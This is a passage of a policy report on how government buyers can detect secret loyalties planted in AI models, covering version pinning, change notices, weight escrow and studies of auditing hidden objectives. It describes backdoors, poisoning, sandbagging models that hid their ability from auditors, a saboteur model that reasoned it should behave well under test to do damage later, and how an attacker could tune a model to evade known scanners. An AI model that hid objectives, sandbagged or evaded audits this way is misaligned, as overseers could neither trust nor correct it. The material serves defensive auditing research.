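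Many products also use a router, which sends each question to one of several models, perhaps a small one for easy questions and a larger one for hard ones. Approving only the largest model leaves the others unchecked. The buyer needs a hash for every model the router can reach. It also needs one for the router itself, because a small change to the router's rules could send all questions about one company to a particular model.

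Tools are harder to verify. A buyer can freeze a search tool's code and the list of sites it may visit, and have the hardware measure both. But the buyer can't hash in advance the web pages the tool will retrieve, and any of them might contain a trigger or a slanted account. So the buyer also needs a log of what the tool returned and which model received it. A record of this kind let users catch Grok 4 looking up its owner's opinions.

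## What do version pinning, change notices and weight escrow add?

A buyer that knows which model is running today doesn't know which will be running next month. An audit covers one version, and vendors release new versions every few months or more often. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Sol seven weeks later, according to endoflife.date, a site that tracks product lifetimes. An agency that audited GPT-6.1 Sol and then switched to GPT-6.2 Sol would have no audit of the model it was using.

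An attacker who expects a thorough review at the start of a contract can also wait and add the loyalty in a later update. The update needn't be large, since Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to create a simple backdoor.

Version pinning keeps a product on one version until the customer chooses another. Change control is the procedure for making that choice. The vendor describes a proposed change, the customer tests it, and a named official approves or rejects it. Both sides keep a record, and the vendor keeps the old version ready in case the new one causes problems.

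### What a version name fixes

Vendors already offer programmers a form of pinning. A customer can request a dated snapshot, such as gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07, or an alias, such as gpt-5-mini, which the vendor can later point at a different snapshot. In *Clarification needed* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer whose snapshot was about to be retired asked whether switching to the alias was a safe way to migrate. It wouldn't be safe for an audited system, because the vendor would then choose which snapshot the system uses.

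A model name is the vendor's label, and even one with a date in it doesn't guarantee that the model stays the same. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company's list of retirement dates, defines a "legacy" model as one that will no longer receive updates. That suggests active models may receive some, but it is unclear whether those updates change the weights or only the software around them. A contract should therefore pin the hashes of the weights and the surrounding components, as well as the name.

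### How long a pinned version lasts

A customer can stay on a pinned version only until the vendor retires it. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and recent notices have been close to that minimum.

| Model | Date in its name | Retirement date | Time between them | Notice given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 months | 62 days |
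| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months | 61 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months | 61 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 November 2025 | 22 January 2027 | Nearly 15 months | 60 days |

Some older models lasted longer, such as Claude Haiku 3, a small model that was available for about 25 months. These dates apply to platforms that Anthropic operates. Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service set their own schedules, so an agency buying through a cloud company has to check that company's dates.

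OpenAI's notice periods vary more. Its *Deprecations* page shows six months' notice for several image models being removed on 1 December 2026. The GPT-5 snapshot from August 2025 is due to shut down on 11 December, after 16 months. But *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, a blog's guide to the policy, puts the minimum notice for preview models at two weeks. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons.

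These lifetimes leave little time for a slow audit. If an audit takes three months and a model lasts twelve, an agency that starts auditing on release day can use the approved model for nine months. To avoid a gap, it must begin auditing the successor by the end of the ninth month after release, so a 60-day notice would arrive about a month too late. Anthropic reduces this problem by publishing an earliest retirement date for each active model, which lets an agency plan before the formal notice arrives. The agency would still be safer with a contract that keeps the approved version available until the replacement's audit is finished.

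### Notice under the GSA clause

GSA's clause, in force since October 2026, gives agencies some warning of changes but no right to veto them. The title of the relevant part also changed between drafts, from "change management" to "Change Notification", as the law firm Wiley noted in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026).

Will reported that a contractor has seven calendar days to tell the government about a material change that weakens guardrails or behavioural constraints, materially increases bias, or degrades performance or truthfulness. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, adds that the notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects found.

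The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so the notice can come long after the update. If a vendor released an update on 1 March and discovered on 20 April that it had weakened a guardrail, it could wait until 27 April to report the problem. By then, staff would have used the weakened model for eight weeks. As with the clause's 72-hour rule, a planted loyalty might never trigger a notice.

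The contractor must also use "reasonable efforts" to give the government access to a new model and its documentation before discontinuing or replacing the old one. According to Zava, the minimum overlap is 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The March draft required this access outright, according to Holland & Knight (2026). GSA softened the requirement in June, and the law firm PilieroMazza described the new wording as "far less burdensome" for contractors.

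The duty is weaker still when another company controls the model. The contractor then has five business days to pass on that company's retirement notice, and must make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available. This exception could cover a large share of government contracts. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement told GSA in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most contractors integrate or use models they don't control. If a developer gave a contractor two weeks' notice of a preview model's retirement, and the contractor took all five business days to pass it on, the agency would have about one week left.

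An agency could negotiate stronger terms. The June draft required 30 days' written notice before material changes, according to Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding Requirements for Government Contractors* (2026). For an audited system, the contract should require advance notice of every change to a pinned component, even those the vendor considers harmless, because otherwise the vendor decides which changes the buyer gets to examine.

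### What a buyer can test in 15 or 30 days

The evaluation period is useful mainly because both models are available at once. An agency can send requests its staff have already made to both models and have reviewers read the pairs of answers that differ in substance. Zava recommends a similar comparison for private buyers, covering acceptable answers, failed tasks, speed and cost. To detect hidden loyalties, the reviewers would also look for differences that consistently favour one person, company or state.

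Running enough requests is manageable, but reading the answers takes much longer. If a loyalty affects one request in 10,000, the chance of missing it in n independent requests is 0.9999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at about 30,000 requests, or 2,000 a day over 15 days. If a tenth of the pairs of answers differed and a reviewer could judge 50 pairs a day, the review would take 60 reviewer-days.

The calculation also assumes that the agency's requests include the circumstances that trigger the loyalty. The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger built appeared only when users held certain extreme views, and an archive of ordinary office requests might include none from such users. The comparison can also reveal only what changed between versions, so it would miss a bias that both share, such as understating the same army's strength.

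Checking how the vendor trained the successor takes far more computing. Replaying 5% of the training run of the hypothetical 5-trillion-parameter model would take about 100 million GPU-hours. Finishing in 30 days would require nearly 140,000 H100s, or twice as many to finish in 15. Auditors would therefore have to check the training as it happened, or well before release.

The clause's distinction between major and minor versions makes sense for ordinary quality testing, since a small update should break fewer things. It makes less sense for hidden loyalties, because someone could add one in a small round of post-training. A version number alone doesn't prove that a minor update started from weights the government has already audited, but if the vendor can prove this, auditors could concentrate on the new data and training steps.

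The agency also needs to control its own tests. OpenAI's Evals service, which let customers test models, was scheduled to shut down on 30 November 2026, the day Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5. An agency that kept its tests only in a vendor's service could lose them just when it needed to evaluate a replacement.

### How escrow works

Pinning and notice periods help only while the vendor keeps the old version. Escrow preserves a copy that the vendor can't alter or withdraw.

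In ordinary software escrow, a vendor deposits a program's source code and build instructions with an independent agent. A contract between the vendor, customer and agent lists the conditions for releasing them to the customer, which typically include the vendor going bankrupt, closing or failing to maintain the product. If the customer says that one of these has happened, the vendor can usually object, and an arbitrator may have to decide. A released copy normally comes with a licence to maintain the customer's own system, but not to sell the program. Customers can also pay the agent to check that the deposit is complete and builds into a working program.

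A deposit for an AI model would need to contain more:

- the approved weights, both at full precision and in the compressed form that the vendor serves
- the tokenizer, system prompt, templates, router and software needed to run the model
- the training code, settings and logs, with selected checkpoints
- the post-training data in full, and the root of a hash tree for the pretraining data

At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 5-trillion-parameter model would take up 10 terabytes, which is easy to store. Keeping every checkpoint would take far more space. The vendor could keep the pretraining documents itself, because investigators could use the root to detect any later alteration. They could not use it to recover deleted documents, so the contract should also require the vendor to keep the documents for a fixed period.

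#### Guarding the deposit

The obvious objection to escrow for a vendor is the risk of theft, because the weights may be its most valuable property and a second copy gives spies a second target. The escrow agent should therefore keep the copy encrypted and offline, and no one should be able to open it alone.

Secret sharing, a standard cryptographic method, can divide the key. In a two-of-three version, the key is the height at which a randomly sloped line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. The vendor, the agency and the escrow agent each receive one other point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but one point gives no information about the key. If a release condition were met, the agency and the escrow agent could open the deposit without the vendor. The vendor would have to trust them not to open it improperly, and might want a court or a fourth party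 involved.

Encryption also makes it easier to deposit the wrong model. Leaders who had ordered a hidden loyalty could deposit a clean copy and run the compromised one. To prevent this, the escrow agent could open the deposit in a protected hardware environment, compute the hash of the weights and compare it with the hash reported by the agency's servers. It should do this before the model enters service and again for every update, because a vendor that deposits weights only after an accusation can choose which ones to hand over.

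### Three uses for the deposit

Weight escrow can keep a service running if its vendor fails. The agency would need the deposited weights, a licence, suitable chips and people able to run the model. Used this way, escrow provides no assurance against a hidden loyalty, because any loyalty in the model would remain after the vendor failed.

A deposit can also serve as a fixed reference copy. If the vendor won't offer hardware attestation, the service's answers can be compared with those of the escrowed model. If a hash doesn't match, investigators can compare the deployed weights with the escrowed ones to see what changed. The escrow agent can run both comparisons itself, without releasing anything to the agency.

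The third use of escrow is as evidence, and this is where it adds the most against hidden loyalties. An audit with today's methods might miss something that better tools would find in five years. If the weights still exist, investigators can examine them again and rerun old requests to see which decisions the loyalty may have affected. They can also work out when the loyalty appeared. If 16 successive versions were deposited and the last is known to be compromised, four tests would identify the first compromised version, as long as the behaviour persisted once it had begun. The training records from that version would then help investigators tell whether the cause was outside data or an employee.

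Escrow release conditions written for bankruptcy wouldn't allow access to the weights when tampering is suspected. The contract would need to permit access on reasonable suspicion, probably with approval from someone outside both the vendor and the agency that bought the model. It would also have to require that the weights be kept long after the model is retired.

According to Zava, the GSA clause requires contractors to permanently delete government data and custom developments, including fine-tuned weights, copies and backups, when they close out a contract, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. This protects confidential data, but it could also destroy evidence of a hidden loyalty by erasing the model version in which an insider planted it. Before closeout, an agency should direct the contractor in writing to keep the weights, and should move them into escrow.

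Anthropic already preserves the weights of its retired models. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the January 2026 retirement of that model as the company's first to go through the full process, which also includes interviewing the model. Anthropic's reasons include the drawbacks of retirement for users and researchers, safety risks and the models' possible welfare. The preserved weights are useful for later investigations, but they aren't in escrow, because Anthropic holds the copies itself. A buyer who suspected the company's leaders would have to ask those leaders for the evidence.

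### Security fixes and newer models

Pinning can delay security fixes. If users find a way around a model's safety rules, an agency that insists on a full audit before any update may leave staff using a model with a known flaw for months. A flaw in the server software is easier to handle because the vendor can repair it and publish a new hash without changing the weights. When the weights need to change, the contract could allow an emergency update for a limited period. The vendor would still deposit the new version in escrow and keep the old one available, and the agency could restrict the model to less sensitive work until it finished testing.

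An attacker could also exploit an emergency procedure by giving a convincing security reason for a malicious change. The temporary approval should therefore expire automatically, so that a vendor can't avoid a full review by declaring one emergency after another.

Pinning also leaves agencies on weaker models. With releases seven weeks apart, an agency using a nine-month-old version would be five releases behind. For drafting emails, the latest model is probably more useful than a fixed one. For intelligence analysis or code in a weapon system, it seems better to accept an older model and audit perhaps one version a year, skipping those in between. Keeping old models available would cost money, since Anthropic retires them partly to free computing capacity for new ones. An agency that wanted a longer guarantee might have to pay for dedicated servers.

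## Can auditors find a hidden objective?

Version pinning and escrow give auditors a fixed model to examine, but this only helps if they can find what is wrong with it. Researchers measure that ability with a blind test, often called an auditing game. A red team trains a hidden objective into a model and usually trains the model not to disclose it. A blue team, which doesn't know the objective, has a limited time to identify it. Because the red team knows the objective, a referee can grade the blue team's report, which nobody can do after an audit of a commercial model.

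A good test also includes clean models. A blue team that called every model compromised would never miss a hidden objective, but its reports would be useless to a buyer. Several of the best-known studies leave clean models out.

### The 2025 auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues ran the auditing game that most later work builds on. They trained their model to conceal its objective, which was reward hacking: exploiting mistakes in the scoring used for reinforcement learning instead of doing what users want. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four human teams investigated the model blind and three found the objective.

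Lamerton and Roger report that asking the model about its objective in that study succeeded 0% of the time under realistic conditions, but that sparse autoencoders, a tool for reading a model's internal activity, could recover the objective. Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). The keys to winning were tools for inspecting the model's internal activity and searching its training data, which a customer with black-box access doesn't have.

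Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique that doesn't require access to the model's weights. The auditor formats the text so that the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to hide something when it answers may still reveal it when it writes as the user. An ordinary chat window doesn't allow this, so an agency would have to ask the vendor for control over the formatting.

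The game showed that skilled people can sometimes find an objective that a model has learned to deny. It didn't test whether they can find a secret loyalty, because reward hacking doesn't serve a principal.

### Reading a model's internal activity

As a language model reads text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Most white-box methods look for patterns in these activations.

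Interest in these methods grew after two studies in 2024. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in models and found that the backdoors survived safety training. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour could hide a backdoor instead of removing it. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues then showed that a very simple white-box method could detect such models.

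To build a linear probe of this kind, researchers collect a model's activations on pairs of contrasting texts, such as an honest and a deceptive answer to the same question. They average the activations for each group and subtract the honest average from the deceptive one, which gives a direction, d. For a new input with activations h, the score is d · h, the sum of the products of the matching numbers. A high score means that the model's internal state resembles its state on the deceptive examples.

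*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises tests of a probe on sleeper agents. Given one input on which the model was about to misbehave and one on which it wasn't, the probe ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time. It worked even when the contrasting texts used to build it were generic and contained no hint of the trigger.

However, the probe detects misbehaviour only as it happens, so someone still has to give the model an input that contains the trigger. That makes probes better suited to monitoring a model in use than to auditing it before purchase. When misbehaviour is rare, though, most of the alarms can be false. Suppose a probe catches 99% of bad responses and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, and a loyalty affects one request in 10,000. In a million requests, the probe would catch 99 of the 100 bad responses and raise about 10,000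 false alarms.

A sparse autoencoder helps auditors who don't yet know what to look for. It rewrites the activations as a weighted sum:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. Researchers train the autoencoder to reproduce the activations while keeping nearly all the f values at zero for any given text. They then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and label the feature accordingly, for example "criticism of regulation".

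Sheshadri and colleagues trained a model to be sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. An automated auditor that could only chat with the model identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts. It succeeded in 8 of 16 when given a list of the model's internal features that were active during ordinary questions. Several of those features concerned AI governance.

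Other studies have used these tools on behaviour that the researchers already knew how to produce. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes two models, each with three planted objectives, including promoting a fictional brand of dessert. The researchers found features tied to each objective, and suppressing them cut the behaviour from 100% of the relevant answers to none. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports features that separated prompts with a known trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, although suppressing those features did not always stop the behaviour. Both results would help an investigator confirm a suspicion, but neither study involved a blind search.

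### Automated auditors

People who have played an auditing game can't play it again, because they know the answer. AI agents can start each run without that knowledge, so researchers can repeat a game hundreds of times and compare tools.

Anthropic's agent solved the Marks game in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick to its early guesses. When Anthropic ran many copies and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent, so these rates may overstate the agent's ability. A different agent, which held hundreds of conversations at once, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

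AuditBench is a larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 14 hidden behaviours, in four versions each, making 56 models. The versions differed in how the model learned the behaviour (from documents describing it or from sample conversations) and in how strongly the researchers then trained it not to confess. In one behaviour, a secret loyalty, the model subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy. The researchers say in their summary that ordinary questioning often fails to reveal this loyalty.

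The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the target and usually had one extra tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess was right.

| Extra tool | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many passages for the target to continue | Black-box, with control of formatting | 58.0% |
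| A helper model has the target write users' messages | Black-box, with control of formatting | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes the opening words of the target's answers | Black-box, with control of formatting | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Changing the target's activations to make it more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

White-box tools did surprisingly badly. On models trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. The attempt to make models more honest often led them to confess to misconduct they hadn't engaged in, and the agent wasted time investigating these false confessions.

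The agent, Haiku 4.5, was part of the problem. One model faked solutions to programming problems, and its features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent would probably use the same evidence better, so these results reflect Haiku 4.5's ability as much as the quality of the tools.

The hardest models to audit had learned from sample conversations and had the stronger training not to confess. The agent succeeded on them only 22.2% of the time across all tools, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points. A vendor's leaders could easily train a model in both these ways.

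One of the successes is encouraging for detecting loyalties that depend on who the user is. Sheshadri and colleagues trained a model to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped uncover this. But when the agent had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated such users and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on the version. The same method might expose a model that favours one ministry's staff.

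AuditBench can't show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model that has no planted behaviour, because every model in it has one and the agent always submits guesses.

### Telling compromised models from clean ones

Two blind tests did include clean models, with very different results.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. Two other versions were benign. Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and one researcher had two hours to judge from the results which of the five were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the two benign models.

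This was an easy case because the saboteurs had not learned to hide from auditors, but the automated reports alone exposed only one of the three. Petri had correctly marked individual conversations with the other two as sabotage, but the software lost this evidence when it averaged the scores and summarised thousands of transcripts. The researcher found it by reading the worst-scoring conversations himself. A government buyer that requires only summary scores from a vendor could miss the same evidence.

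The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, took part in a much harder auditing game. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model hides how capable it is. A red team supplied two sandbagging models and three benign ones. The auditors, a blue team of three or four people, had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, question the models and use probes.

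The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It was more than 90% confident that each of the benign models was sandbagging, and it concluded that the only model fit for deployment was Cedar, which was a sandbagger. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate the answers of a smaller, weaker model, so its mistakes looked like a real lack of ability. One of the benign models was that same smaller model with extra layers that did nothing.

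The red team had also given some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, which set off the deception probes. The probes correctly flagged deception in one sandbagging model, but by then the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. After the game, the researchers tried sparse autoencoders and other methods, which showed some promise, but they found no strong evidence that these would have changed the result.

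The blue team then got 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full abilities of the sandbagging models. This exposed Cedar and helped clear one benign model. But the training sometimes improved benign models too, and the blue team lost confidence in its one earlier correct accusation, so it finished with two out of five.

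This method depends on auditors knowing what a correct answer looks like. They can show a model how to solve a maths problem, but if they suspect it of a hidden loyalty, they don't know which of its judgements to correct.

### A loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger ran the closest test so far of a loyalty to a named person. Their loyal models were versions of Qwen-2.5 with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The models showed the loyalty in about 70% of new conversations that met the hidden conditions, and in at most 1 of 100 conversations about other politicians.

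Lamerton and Roger varied how much the auditors knew. At the lowest level, the auditors knew only that models can have hidden objectives. At higher levels, they knew that the objective might be a secret loyalty, and at some of these levels they also knew what activated it or who the principal was. The researchers collected 30 responses for each combination of model, technique and level.

They used five fixed black-box techniques:

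- asking the model directly
- writing the start of its answer
- writing the start of its private notes
- having it continue plain text
- having it write the user's messages as well as its own

None of the five techniques revealed the loyalty until the auditors knew which politician was the principal, even when they knew the activating conditions. With the politician's name, direct questioning succeeded in 7–17% of attempts on the models whose training examples had not been diluted with ordinary conversations. On the diluted models, no technique succeeded more than about 3% of the time.

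The techniques produced no confirmed false alarms on the original Qwen models, but confirmation relied on information that real auditors wouldn't have. An AI judge picked out suspicious responses, and the researchers then checked each one against their own description of the loyalty, rejecting about a third. Without that description, auditors would find it much harder to tell a true confession from one that the model had made up to please them.

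Petri did no better at the lower levels. When its instructions described the loyalty in full, the three loyal models showed the behaviour in 40–50% of their conversations with it. But the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model gave similar-looking answers in 70%. So even an auditor who suspected exactly the right loyalty could have been more confident in accusing a clean model than a loyal one.

Comparing results across principals works better. When the researchers ran the five techniques on the 7-billion-parameter model with full knowledge of the loyalty, the techniques succeeded 18% of the time for the true principal and 4–8% of the time for four other politicians. An auditor could repeat this test for every plausible principal and condition. Testing 200 principals under 50 conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such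 a broad search too expensive and suggest starting with the likeliest principals. A government might afford it for an important system, especially if its intelligence agencies could shorten the list, but the search would still fail if the list left out the right principal or condition.

Reading the training data worked much better than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 read random samples of 100 training conversations and rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5. When 12.5% of the data was planted, 5 of the 7 conversations with the highest rating were planted. This fell to 3 of 5 when 6.25% was planted, and 1 of 3 at about 3%. The monitor needed no information about the loyalty, and even one correctly flagged conversation could start an investigation.

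These examples were common, though, and easy to notice because they showed an assistant encouraging extremists. Souly and colleagues planted only 0.00016% of the training text in the largest models they poisoned. If all documents were the same length, a monitor would have to read about 600,000 of them, on average, to find a planted one. A monitor would also probably see nothing wrong with the lists of numbers that passed on a preference for an animal in the subliminal learning experiments.

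The study's models were also small by current standards, and the loyalty was narrow and didn't appear reliably in Petri's conversations. Zero successes in 30 responses is still compatible with a true success rate of nearly 10%. Lamerton and Roger tested no white-box methods, so it is unknown whether a probe or a sparse autoencoder would have exposed this loyalty.

### Scanners for backdoors

If an auditor has the weights, as with any open-weight model, software can search for a backdoor automatically. The best-known scanner is *Trigger in the Haystack*, which Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2026. It lets the model write freely and relies on it repeating fragments of the poisoned text it has memorised, including the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors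 and none of 13 clean ones. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

That is an impressive result for backdoors triggered by a fixed phrase, but a loyalty may respond to a subject or a type of user, with no fixed phrase for the model to memorise. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor that activates when someone is obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 passages that the model wrote freely related to the trigger, and it was an innocent question about a book title.

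Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for triggers without running the model, by ranking every token in the vocabulary using only the weights. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. When Khilar trained eight more models with a penalty designed to defeat the method, it no longer ranked the trigger first overall. An attacker who knows which scanner a government uses could train a model to evade it in the same way.

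Some planted behaviours have no trigger phrase, such as a model that praises one company whenever it summarises a market. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, built a scanner for this kind of poisoning. They trained models to insert chosen content, such as a mention of Guatemala, whenever they did one particular task, such as writing verse. The scanner compares a model with its base, the version before the suspect training, in two stages:

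1. It gives both models the same text for each of 141 tasks and measures how much their predictions of the next token differ. It keeps the three tasks with the largest average difference.
2. It collects answers from both models on those tasks and looks for words that recur in at least 60% of the suspect model's answers but never appear in the base model's.

On the main set of Llama models, the method correctly identified the poisoned task in 56 of 108 poisoned models. These included 45 of the 53 models in which the poisoning had worked well, with the planted content appearing in at least 60% of the relevant answers. The method wrongly flagged 1 of 30 clean models, because that model had learned to say "make sure" often. Without comparison with the base model, the second stage detected 107 of the 108 poisoned models when told which task to examine, but it also flagged 28 of the 30 clean ones.

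The auditor's list must also include the poisoned task. When Sun and colleagues removed it, the scanner passed 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean.

### What more access buys

Plain chat is enough to find behaviour that appears in many conversations. An agency that could also control the formatting could use the three best tools in AuditBench, which raised the success rate by 16 to 22 percentage points. This is a modest request, because the vendor doesn't have to hand over its weights. However, it would not have exposed the loyalty to the politician, since Lamerton and Roger tried the same kinds of technique without success.

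The scanner that Sun and colleagues built also works without the weights. It needs the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each position, from both the suspect model and its base model. A vendor could provide these through a restricted service. But the scanner can only find what changed between the two models. If an outsider introduced the loyalty by poisoning the pretraining data, or the vendor's leaders trained it into the base model, both models would have it and the scanner would not detect it.

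Access to the weights lets auditors use probes, sparse autoencoders and trigger scanners, and train the model to see how it responds. The evidence so far supports asking for this access mainly because different methods catch different things, not because white-box auditors can be expected to succeed where black-box auditors fail. The training data may be more useful than the weights. It was important in the Marks game, and in Lamerton and Roger's study, auditors with no prior knowledge of the loyalty could find it only with the training data. Access to this data is most useful against loyalties planted by outsiders or dishonest employees, because an honest vendor could provide all of it, whereas leaders who had planted a loyalty would try to leave the incriminating data out.

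### How realistic are the planted objectives?

The planted objectives are probably easier to find than a loyalty hidden by a capable adversary. Researchers usually add them in a short burst of training at the end, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that this changes a small and readable part of the model's internal activity. Someone inside a vendor could instead instill the same objective gradually over months of training. They could also buy or build the known auditing tools and keep adjusting the model until it passed, as Khilar did against a single method. In the sandbagging game, the blue team lost even though the rules barred the red team from training its models to defeat white-box detectors.

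The auditors in these studies had handicaps too. Some had only hours or days, and others relied on a small model that used its tools badly. In AuditBench and the sandbagging game, the auditors also had no access to the training data. A government could spend months auditing a model and use much stronger agents.

None of these tests included a loyal model that chooses its own methods of serving its principal across all of its work. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness and independence this requires. Such a loyalty might be easier to detect in one respect, because the model would have to work out what its principal wanted and might do so in its written reasoning. One of the saboteurs that Treutlein and colleagues trained wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. But it also considered whether it was in a test, and reasoned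 that it might gain more freedom to do damage later by behaving well.

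## What does a clean audit prove?

A clean audit is evidence that a model has no secret loyalty, but it is less conclusive than finding one, which shows that the loyalty exists. How strong the evidence from a clean audit is depends on how often the same audit would catch a loyalty that was there.

### How far a clean result moves the odds

Suppose 1% of models have a secret loyalty and the audit never raises a false alarm. Out of 10,000 models, 100 have a secret loyalty. If auditors catch 10% of these, they flag 10 models and pass 9,990, of which 90 have a secret loyalty. A model that passes therefore has a 0.90% chance of having one, barely below the original 1%. If auditors catch 90%, they pass 9,910 models, 10 of them with a secret loyalty, and the probability falls to 0.10%.

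In general, if p is the probability of a loyalty before the audit and d is the detection rate, the probability after a clean result is:

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

| Detection rate | Probability after a clean result, starting from 1% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00% | 10.0% |
| 10% | 0.90% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 0.10% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Nobody knows the right starting probability, and the 1% is only an illustration. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues in less than a page that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, because a capable backdoor would be hard to get past the company's detection methods and few people would have a motive to plant one. An argument like this already relies partly on detection, so a buyer who uses it as a starting point and then lowers the probability again after a clean audit could count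 some of the same evidence twice.

False alarms also affect what a pass proves. If the audit flags a fraction d of loyal models and a fraction f of clean ones, a pass multiplies the odds of a loyalty by (1 − d)/(1 − f). When f is larger than d, passing makes a loyalty *more* likely. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Petri flagged 40% of conversations with the smallest model when it was loyal and 70% when it was untrained. At those rates, one clean conversation would double the odds of a loyalty, though 20 conversations per model is too few to trust the exact figure.

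### Where the detection rate comes from

The detection rate has to be measured in blind trials with planted loyalties. Rates in the trials so far range from zero to about 90%, depending on the behaviour, the tools and what the auditors knew, so a buyer needs the rate for an audit like its own.

Establishing a high detection rate takes many trials. To be 95% confident that auditors catch at least 90% of loyalties, a buyer would want to see them catch 29 out of 29. For a detection rate of at least 99%, at the same confidence, they would have to catch about 300 without a miss. AuditBench, the largest of the tests described above, had only 56 models.

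Repeating a weak audit doesn't easily solve this problem, because the misses are unlikely to be independent. A loyalty that one technique doesn't trigger may not respond to similar techniques either. Lamerton and Roger's five black-box techniques all failed until the auditors knew the principal's name. Even if the misses were independent, five audits that each had a 10% chance of success would together catch 41% of loyalties.

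A real adversary may also evade the auditors better than the red team did in the trials. Suppose the auditors catch 90% of loyalties like the planted ones, but half of real loyalties come from attackers who rehearsed against the audit, and the auditors catch only 10% of those. The overall detection rate is then 50%, and the probability that a model with a clean result has a hidden loyalty is 0.50% instead of 0.10%. The attackers who rehearsed would be responsible for nine in ten of the loyalties the audit misses, and they are probably the ones a government should worry about most.

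### Backdoors that no practical audit can find

Even a very good audit may be unable to find some backdoors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company is dishonest and wants to sell applicants a way to get approved by slightly changing the amount they ask for.

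The first construction uses digital signatures and works on any classifier. The company keeps a secret signing key and builds the matching public check into the model. The check treats part of each application as a message and another part, such as the last few digits of the amount, as a possible signature. The signature is almost always invalid, and the model decides normally. If it is valid, the check sets the answer instead.

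Forging a signature is infeasible as long as one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography assumes they do. An auditor with black-box access therefore can't find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. White-box access wouldn't help the auditor find such an input either, but it might reveal the part of the model that checks signatures, which Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide.

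The second construction does hide from an auditor who has the weights and the training data, but it covers a much narrower class of models. In the main version, the trainer picks the first layer's weights at random and trains only the last layer. The decision depends on whether this sum is positive or negative:

w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + w₂ cos(2π(g₂·x + b₂)) + …

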